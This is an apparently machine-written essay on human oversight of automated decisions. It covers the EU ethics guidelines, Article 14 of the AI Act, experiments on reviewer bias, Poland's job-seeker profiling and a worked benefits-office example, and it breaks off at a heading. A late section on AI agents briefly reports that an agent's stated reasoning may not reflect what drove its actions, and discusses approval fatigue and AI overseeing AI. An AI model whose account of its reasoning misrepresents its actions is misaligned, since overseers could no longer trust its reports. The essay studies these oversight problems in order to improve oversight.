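# Meaningful human control over automated decisions: beyond the oversight requirement in AI ethics guidelines

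## What AI ethics guidelines ask of humans in automated decisions

Public authorities and companies use computer systems to decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, or to advise the staff who decide. People can lose their income or their home through such decisions, and the bodies that write ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) have asked that humans keep some control over them. The standard version of this demand in the European Union is "human agency and oversight", the first of seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The demand is also made outside Europe. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already treated human oversight as critical in its AI Principles of 2019, which it later updated. Critics hold that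 the European requirement is too narrow, and whether they are right depends on exactly what the text contains.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles by a score or recommendation. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to which systems European law treats as high-risk, gives examples of both kinds. One system checks an application for social benefits against outside databases and then makes a decision. Another works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and sends a recommendation to a case handler. The unemployment decision also counts as automated under this definition, even though an official makes the final decision.

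The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, such as a claimant or a borrower. A reviewer is a person who checks the system's outputs and may override them. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, such as a welfare office or a bank. The legal definition is a little wider. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. The deployer is often a different organisation from the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

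### The expert group and its seven requirements

The European Commission published the guidelines, but an independent body wrote them. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group released a first draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

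The group had 52 members. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft by the German campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch, records complaints that business interests dominated the group and that it had too little time to deliberate, with 14 working groups meeting in parallel. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that industry members then got the unalterable principles, or "red lines", deleted from the text. The guidelines were thus negotiated, which may explain some of their qualifications, such as "where possible".

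The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. For the ethical part, it derived seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). The first is human agency and oversight. The others concern a system's technical robustness and safety, its handling of privacy and data, its transparency, its fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), its effects on society and the environment, and accountability for it. An assessment list turns these requirements into questions that developers and deployers can choose to answer about their own systems. Organisations tried out a pilot version between June and December 2019, and the group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020.

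### Fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight

The requirement of human agency and oversight has three parts, the first of which is fundamental rights. Where a system might harm these rights, the group wanted an impact assessment before development began. Assessors should ask whether developers can reduce the risks, or whether the risks are justifiable as necessary in a democratic society to respect the rights and freedoms of others. The group also called for ways for outsiders to give feedback on systems that may infringe rights. Unlike a check on a system's outputs, an assessment this early can lead to a decision not to build the system.

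The group used "human agency" to mean users' ability to make informed, autonomous decisions regarding AI systems. Users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system and interact with it to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to assess or challenge it themselves. The group also worried about manipulation, in which a system steers people's behaviour through processes they do not notice. The guidelines mention deception, herding and conditioning as threats to autonomy. The group considered it key that users have a right not to face fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

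The word "users" does not quite fit everyone this passage covers. Someone who types questions into a chatbot is a user in the ordinary sense. A claimant whose file a system scores overnight may never see the system, yet the right in Article 22 protects such people. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the group counted as end-users all those who engage with a system "directly or indirectly", and assigned everyone else it affects to the broader society. The passage on agency therefore includes decision subjects, but mainly through the Article 22 right, while its advice about knowledge and tools fits people who operate a system or talk to it.

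Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor a system and intervene in, override or stop it. The expert group intended it to help ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm. The guidelines list three forms of oversight.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A benefits office would fit this description if an official could intervene in each claim before the system's result took effect. The group added that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no examples, but a person would have no time to intervene when a bank's system screens card payments in a fraction of a second, and requiring someone to read every message a spam filter blocks would defeat the filter's purpose.

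Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it once it runs. In the same benefits office, staff might help set the score at which the system flags a claim and then watch the monthly error figures, without opening individual files.

Human-in-command is the widest form. People oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it in a particular situation, set how much discretion staff keep, or make sure that somebody can override its decisions. The guidelines mention the override under human-in-command, although the person who exercises it will often be a reviewer handling a single case. The boundaries between the forms are loose, and one office can have all of them at once, with a caseworker in the loop, an analyst on it, and a director in command.

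The group also insisted that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandates. It allowed the amount of oversight to vary with the field of application and the risk, but added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. Under this rule, oversight is one safeguard among several, and a deployer may replace part of it with others. The guidelines do not specify how much testing makes up for a given loss of oversight, or who decides.

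The guidelines discuss how a decision subject can get a particular decision changed mostly outside the requirement of human agency and oversight. The group treated the ability to contest a decision as part of the principle of fairness. Under the procedural side of fairness, people should be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and by the humans who operate them, and to seek effective redress. To do so, they must be able to identify who is accountable for the decision, and the process behind it must be explicable. The guidelines also cover redress under accountability, the last of the seven requirements, where the group asked for accessible mechanisms and for particular attention to vulnerable people. The European Commission's summary puts redress in the same place. The section on human agency and oversight touches on contesting decisions only where it mentions users who can, where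 possible, challenge the system, and channels for outside feedback.

### From the guidelines to Article 14 of the AI Act

The 2019 guidelines are not binding, but the AI Act, a binding regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, refers to them in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under *Recital 7*, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account (Mishcon de Reya's online edition). *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles and paraphrases the first (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In that paraphrase, AI should be a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and functions in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. It does not mention users' informed decisions or the three forms of oversight (in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command). Article 14 does not use those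 three terms either.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The others are stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Most high-risk automated decisions about people fall into the second group.

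The main duty in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page concerns design. Providers must develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures have to be in proportion to the risk, the autonomy of the system and the context. The provider may build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. When the system reaches the deployer, the people responsible for oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

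- to understand its capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- to interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available;
- to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
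- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

In Article 14, the power to reverse an output resembles the guidelines' human-in-the-loop, and monitoring resembles human-on-the-loop. Article 14 also keeps part of human-in-command, the choice not to use the system in a particular situation, but omits the wider review of the system's social and economic effects.

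Article 14 sets a detailed rule for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. When such a system produces a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national legislators can lift this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 sets no number of reviewers for other systems, and it sets no minimum review time or share of errors that reviewers must catch for any system. How to establish compliance is therefore an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. AESIA, the Spanish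 agency that supervises AI, has published a guideline devoted to the article.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. When a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to it. Within these limits, deployers can organise their own staff and resources, so they largely decide how many reviewers there are and how long each case gets. Article 27 keeps the guidelines' impact assessment but places it later in a system's life,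 requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the product systems of Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays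 the same. A welfare office that buys a system in 2026 and never changes it could therefore use it until that date without any duty under Article 14.

### The benefits case

Annex III has a separate entry for public benefits, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The exception for systems that detect financial fraud applies to the neighbouring entry on credit scoring, not to benefits. The legislators singled out this field because people who apply for or receive benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority (*Recital 58*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

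A human check does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a system that searches applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. A case handler then assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes the system as high-risk because the flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. By contrast, a tool that only translates applications falls under an exemption for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

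In an invented case close to the Commission's example, a welfare office handles 10,000 claims a month. Its system flags 500 of them as fraud, 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, and the office suspends all 500. A caseworker has four minutes for each flag and may override it. The claimants are the decision subjects, the caseworker is the reviewer, and the welfare office is the deployer.

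## Human oversight: what reviewers can do and how often they succeed

Green (2022) observes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that policies on government algorithms rely heavily on human review. The caseworker in the benefits case may override any flag, so the office already has human-in-the-loop oversight in the sense of the 2019 guidelines. How well this protects the 100 claimants whom the system wrongly flags each month depends on how often the caseworker notices the errors. Researchers have found, in experiments and in public offices, that reviewers often miss errors, partly because of how people respond to machines and partly because of their working conditions.

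### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide a reviewer's work into monitoring a system and intervening in it. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. To monitor well, reviewers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to do so.

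The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has collected cases in which these conditions were missing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also sets out what deployers should provide, and its demands largely match those of the Dagstuhl group.

Reviewers first need the relevant information. Suppose the benefits system flags a claimant because a tax record shows wages that the claimant never declared. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score cannot discover that the wages belong to someone else with the same name. The caseworker also needs to know benefits law and the mistakes the system typically makes. In the Basque Country, police and later judges used EPV-R, a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret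 its scores.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the task. A reviewer may be able to spot a wrong date of birth in four minutes, but cannot get a payslip from an employer in that time. Reviewing the 500 flags at four minutes each takes about 33 hours a month, so if the office doubled the time per flag, it would need roughly one more working week of staff time each month.

An organisation can set up a body to advise on a system without giving that body the authority to change how the system is used. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

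Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. The EDPS notes that they may hold back for fear of what happens if the system later turns out to have been right. In a benefits office, this fear pushes caseworkers towards upholding fraud flags, because a manager can see the mistake when a cleared claimant is later caught for fraud, while the claimant may be the only person who ever learns that a flag was wrongly upheld. Targets can also discourage reviewers from challenging the system. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax data against the incomes welfare recipients had reported, management put the volume of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

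### Automation bias and selective adherence

Even a well-supported reviewer may defer to an automated system. The EDPS describes a 2023 study of automation bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce reviewers' over-reliance on automated recommendations. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research cited by the EDPS found that simple explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. A deployer therefore cannot assume that adding an explanation to a score will make reviewers more critical of it.

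Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs or prejudices and discounting it when it does not. In the benefits case, a caseworker with automation bias lets wrong flags stand whoever the claimant is, while one who adheres selectively might investigate a flag against a pensioner but accept the same flag against an immigrant without checking. The office's average error rate would not show this difference. Reviewers can also fail through algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

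### Experiments on reviewers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and the Centre publicised its full report in January 2025. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were about 85% accurate, compared with 91 to 92% for the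 generic models.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned the generic group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

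Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between two people. They followed the fair models no more than the discriminatory ones. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more than people who received no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

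The advice nevertheless changed the outcome. Participants who decided alone favoured women. The generic models strongly favoured men, and participants who received their advice discriminated against women. With advice from the fair models, the gender bias disappeared but a nationality bias remained. The reviewers were far from deferential, but they did not stop a discriminatory system from influencing whom they chose.

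Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed selective adherence, following the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. The experiment is less clear on this than the conclusion suggests, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Participants seem to have kept the preferences they already had, without the AI strengthening their effect.

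In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight should move from individual reviewers to an integrated system, with technical checks, training and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment is a limited model of a welfare office, because the stakes were a few euros and nobody checked a flag against a file of evidence.

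A University of Washington experiment also found that biased advice carries over into people's choices. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the design. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. They had no AI advice in the first round. In the others, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the team simulated to control the amount of bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and only details such as names and student societies signalled their race.

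Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which reviewers were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small. When they did adjust one with a large error, they tended to change it by less. This happened whether or not the recommendation came from an algorithm. The final predictions were slightly less accurate than the recommendations, though the difference was not statistically significant. Human oversight did make people more willing to use automated advice, so a deployer could win acceptance for a system by adding a reviewer who does not improve its accuracy.

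Later in 2024, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human and the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues have since set out three standards for effective oversight, the last of which uses this comparison. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder, because the reviewer must recognise a bad output that looks like any other. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together outperform either alone. The benefits office needs error detection, and a reviewer can catch some errors without achieving synergy.

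Some evidence also shows reviewers doing well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of child-welfare services, where staff used a risk score to screen cases. The results were demonstrably better where staff could consider additional information and override the score, which was more feasible where they had experience of making such decisions without it. Access to additional information may explain much of the contrast with the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models no information beyond what participants could see, so the participants had no extra facts with which to correct an error. A caseworker who can phone a claimant to ask about an odd payment is better able to correct one.

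### Job-seeker profiling in Poland, 2014–2019

Poland gave clerks in almost 350 job centres the power to override an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how the system used 24 data points to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview in which clerks had to fit people's answers to fixed options, with 22 options for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work.

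The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Between 2% and 5% of the unemployed fell into the first profile, for people likely to find work quickly. About two thirds fell into the second, which received most of the resources. The third, with around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. A wrong profile could therefore deprive someone of training or other support.

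The government meant the system to advise staff, who would have the final say, but the labour ministry also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly. Clerks could accept or refuse each result in the software, but early statistics indicate that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mainly because they had no time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS also cites heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category.

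Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm seldom overrode it. They found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk might choose a different answer from the list to obtain a different profile, and this would not appear as an override in the statistics. The official rate may therefore understate how much discretion clerks used. This hidden discretion is still a poor safeguard, because it depends on which clerk a job seeker happens to meet and leaves no record that anyone could use to improve the system. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same case, traces the clerks' behaviour to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human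 cognition.

Job seekers had no right to challenge the computer's decision or demand human intervention. Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified the data in a statute, and the government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

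### What an override rate can and cannot show

A very low override rate, like the Polish one, limits how many errors a reviewer can correct. In the benefits case, a reviewer who overrides 1% of the 500 flags overturns five, so at least 95 of the 100 wrongly flagged claimants stay suspended. Higher override rates are harder to interpret.

Suppose the caseworker overrides 30% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. That clears 30 innocent claimants and 20 who committed fraud, and leaves 70 innocent claimants suspended. The caseworker has overridden 50 of 500 flags, a rate of 10%. Someone who picked 50 flags at random would have the same override rate, but because only a fifth of all flags are wrong, they would on average clear 10 innocent claimants and 40 who committed fraud. The table compares these two reviewers with the best and worst possible at the same rate.

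| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong flags overridden (of 100) | Right flags overridden (of 400) | Wrongly suspended | Mistaken outcomes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The caseworker | 10% | 30 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Random choice | 10% | 10 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Best possible | 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Worst possible | 10% | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The caseworker is three times as good as chance at finding wrong flags, but reduces the total number of mistakes only from 100 to 90, because the review clears 30 wrongly flagged people and also lets 20 frauds through. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. On most views, losing the money for rent through a false accusation is worse than a fraud going undetected, which would make the review a considerable gain.

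If a reviewer overrides a share *h* of the wrong flags and a share *f* of the right ones, the override rate is 0.2*h* + 0.8*f*, because 20% of flags are wrong and 80% are right. For the caseworker this gives 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%. Many combinations of *h* and *f* produce the same override rate, so an office has to measure both to judge its reviewers. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the standard psychological model of telling a real signal from noise.

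A high rate of agreement with a system doesn't show how well reviewers correct its errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases and the officers departed from it in exactly those, they corrected every error. If it was wrong in 20%, they corrected at most a quarter of its errors. Determining how well they did requires separate evidence about which recommendations were wrong.

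### Designing and testing oversight

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence. They reply that deployers have usually added a person to a system without designing that person's job, which can be designed and tested like any other safety measure. Gaube and colleagues accordingly define oversight as a deliberate activity carried out by assigned and trained people. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on every file would not count as effective oversight.

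Testing has to come first, because an office normally does not know which of its flags are wrong. In airport security, software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, records whether the screener finds them and gives immediate feedback. The EDPS suggests that similar techniques could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. The benefits office could plant 40 invented files with wrong flags and 40 with right ones among the real cases. If the caseworker overrode 12 of the wrong flags and two of the right ones, the office could estimate that the caseworker overrides 30% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones, which the overall override rate does not show. With so few files, the 30% estimate would be rough (the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%), but the office could add more files each month. The exercise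 would take a little over five hours.

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the system's assessment. The EDPS points to radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement this way, which can reduce automation bias. The benefits caseworker would read the claim first, without knowing why the system flagged it, or how strongly. The EDPS also recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, since research has found that direct exposure to failures reduces automation bias.

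Adding a second reviewer, known as the four-eyes principle, is a more expensive proposal. Two people can judge a case in sequence, or in parallel without knowing each other's answer. The effect depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose two caseworkers with the same abilities judge every flagged case independently. If either one can clear a claimant, they clear 51 of the 100 innocent people but also 39 frauds. If both must agree to clear a claimant, they clear nine innocent people and one fraud. The first rule helps claimants considerably, but total mistakes fall only from 90 with one reviewer to 88. Real reviewers would probably gain less, because two people looking at the same misleading tax record are likely to make the same mistake.

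The EDPS discusses reviewing a sample of decisions when there are too many to check each one. Reviewers then usually find errors after the decision has taken effect, and they don't check decisions outside the sample. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding patterns, such as a high error rate among self-employed claimants, than to protecting any particular claimant. Gaube and colleagues place this work under systemic oversight, in which developers watch aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. They distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who keeps seeing the same error can report it to the developers, who may prevent hundreds of wrong flags with one repair.

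The EDPS also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", based on the assumption that reviewers may themselves be mistaken or biased. Among other things, organisations would justify their use of a system in writing, rotate people through oversight roles and publish the results of tests on their reviewers.

The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Threat Image Projection and early judgement address known weaknesses of human attention, but the EDPS does not show how much they would improve decisions about benefits. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These applications tested whether the template was practical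 and useful, but did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

The EDPS itself says that deployers should not make scapegoats of reviewers when a system fails, and that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. In the benefits case, for example, if developers halved the number of wrong flags to 50, the same caseworker would leave 35 innocent people suspended. To reach that figure by review alone, the caseworker would have to catch 65 of the original 100 wrong flags, more than twice as many as now.

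### When AI agents take too many steps to approve

In the cases so far, the reviewer checks one output per person. An AI agent typically uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, using databases, email and other software. Suppose the welfare office replaces its flagging system with an agent that investigates 500 suspicious claims a month in 20 steps each, requesting bank records, matching names with employers and writing to claimants. The caseworker would then have 10,000 steps to check each month. Four minutes per claim would leave 12 seconds per step, and spending four minutes on every step would take 667 hours a month, the work of about four full-time staff.

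Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents put users in this position. Many agents ask for approval as they work, and users who get many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Checking only the final result is also unreliable, because it can miss errors made along the way. An agent's stated reasoning may mislead users too, since it does not always reflect what drove its actions. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to trust that the agent will follow its plan, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

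Long use of agents may also weaken the skills that oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. A caseworker who has not investigated a claim from scratch for three years will find it harder to see where the agent's investigation went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents at important points. They want deployers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work.

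A different response is to require approval for only some actions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, that a person explicitly confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and that high-risk actions go through independent verification. The model that proposes an action should not be able to authorise it. In the welfare office, the agent might look up records freely, ask the caseworker before it writes to a claimant, and need a separate check before it suspends a payment. This would make the caseworker's load manageable again, but somebody has to classify the steps correctly in advance. A mistaken match between a name and an employer can lead directly to a wrongful suspension, even though the matching step looks harmless. The final check catches the mistake only if the person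 making the check consults the original records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents work together, and that developers may have to restrict what the agents can do before deployment. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They also report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI within their own companies, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

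## The argument that the oversight requirement is too narrow

If the caseworker in the benefits case caught all 100 wrong flags every month, the evidence that reviewers miss errors would no longer count against the welfare office. Some critics would still object that claimants had no part in the process and that nobody may have asked whether the office should look for fraud this way. More time and better training for reviewers don't answer the objection that oversight is too narrow, because it concerns what oversight leaves out even when it works.

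The charge combines objections from several critics. Set out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. Oversight gives control to the people who use or check a system, and none to decision subjects.
2. Overseers act on a system's outputs and cannot reach the rules and aims behind them.
3. The guidelines separate control from contest and redress.
4. A deployer can meet the requirement by having a person present, whatever that person achieves.
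5. The person is there for one purpose, to correct the system's errors.

If all five hold, a deployer could do everything the requirement asks and still leave people subject to decisions that nobody properly controls.

Critics often do not distinguish between the 2019 guidelines, the binding rules on the same subject, and what deployers do in practice. The binding rules are mainly Article 14 of the AI Act and the older Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A critic's premise may be false of the guidelines but true of an office that claims to follow them.

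Some well-known criticism of the guidelines does not concern oversight. *Laying down the law on AI*, a 2019 response from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, supports the guidelines' aims and praises the choice to ground their principles in human rights. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the expert group, wrote it with Daniel Leufer. They share the complaint that business dominated the group, and add that the guidelines are voluntary and leave out the legal component of trustworthy AI. Access Now wanted enforceable safeguards, and red lines to keep AI out of certain areas. These criticisms would apply equally to a much broader oversight requirement without legal force.

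The legal scholar Riikka Koulu comes closer to arguing that the oversight requirement is too narrow. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) examines automated legal decisions in light of EU policy on trustworthy AI, and notes that people often take ethical AI to require human control over automation. In a second article from the same year, Koulu explains that oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is a procedural safeguard that outsiders can observe, but warns that it could become an empty procedural shell. This warning is mainly about what happens to oversight once policymakers rely on it.

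### Human agency and human oversight

The guidelines put agency and oversight under one heading, and some writers use the words as synonyms. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on such requirements, distinguishes between them. It describes human agency as the broad idea that people should be in control, particularly of the important parts of their lives. The guidelines define agency more narrowly, in terms of users' informed decisions about AI systems. Human oversight is the more specific matter of how people supervise a system in use, and the survey regards it as one way to support agency.

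Oversight and agency can exist without each other. When the caseworker checks a flag carefully and clears the claimant, that is oversight, but the claimant has decided nothing and may never hear about the flag. If the office instead let claimants choose between a two-day automated check and a three-week manual one, and explained both honestly, claimants would exercise some agency even if nobody reviewed the automated results.

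The distinction matters because writers commonly justify oversight by appealing to autonomy. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find this justification in the guidelines and throughout the specialist literature, where autonomy means self-determination. It is less clear whose autonomy oversight protects. The power to override a flag directly protects the caseworker's freedom of judgement. It helps the claimant's autonomy only through the result, since someone who keeps their rent money has more choices.

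Kowald and colleagues report a related distinction between active agency, where people play a critical part in a system's design and operation, and passive agency, where a system gives little explanation or people do not know what its interventions may lead to. Most claimants in the benefits case have passive agency at best, even when the caseworker is conscientious. Yet Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) observe in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* that the debate has so far concentrated on oversight.

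### Control for decision subjects

The premise that decision subjects get no control is too strong for the 2019 text. Defenders can point to the Article 22 right, the channels for outside feedback and the demand that users should be able to "challenge" a system. But the expert group qualified that last demand with "where possible", and a claimant counts as a user only if the term is read generously. All three forms of oversight give the power to intervene to people who build, run or direct the system. The Article 22 right mainly entitles a claimant to have a person decide, and that person then has the control.

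The premise holds almost completely for Article 14 of the AI Act, because the powers it lists go to the people the deployer puts in charge of oversight. The GDPR gives decision subjects more powers. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision, people can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. However, they have no influence over the quality of the human review they receive.

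Levitina also describes how adding a human reviewer can leave people worse informed. An organisation may argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated, that Article 22 therefore does not apply, and that it need not tell people about the automation. Claimants who do not know that a system flagged them can hardly object. The AI Act's duty to inform people should solve much of this problem for benefits systems, but not before December 2027.

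### Control over rules and aims

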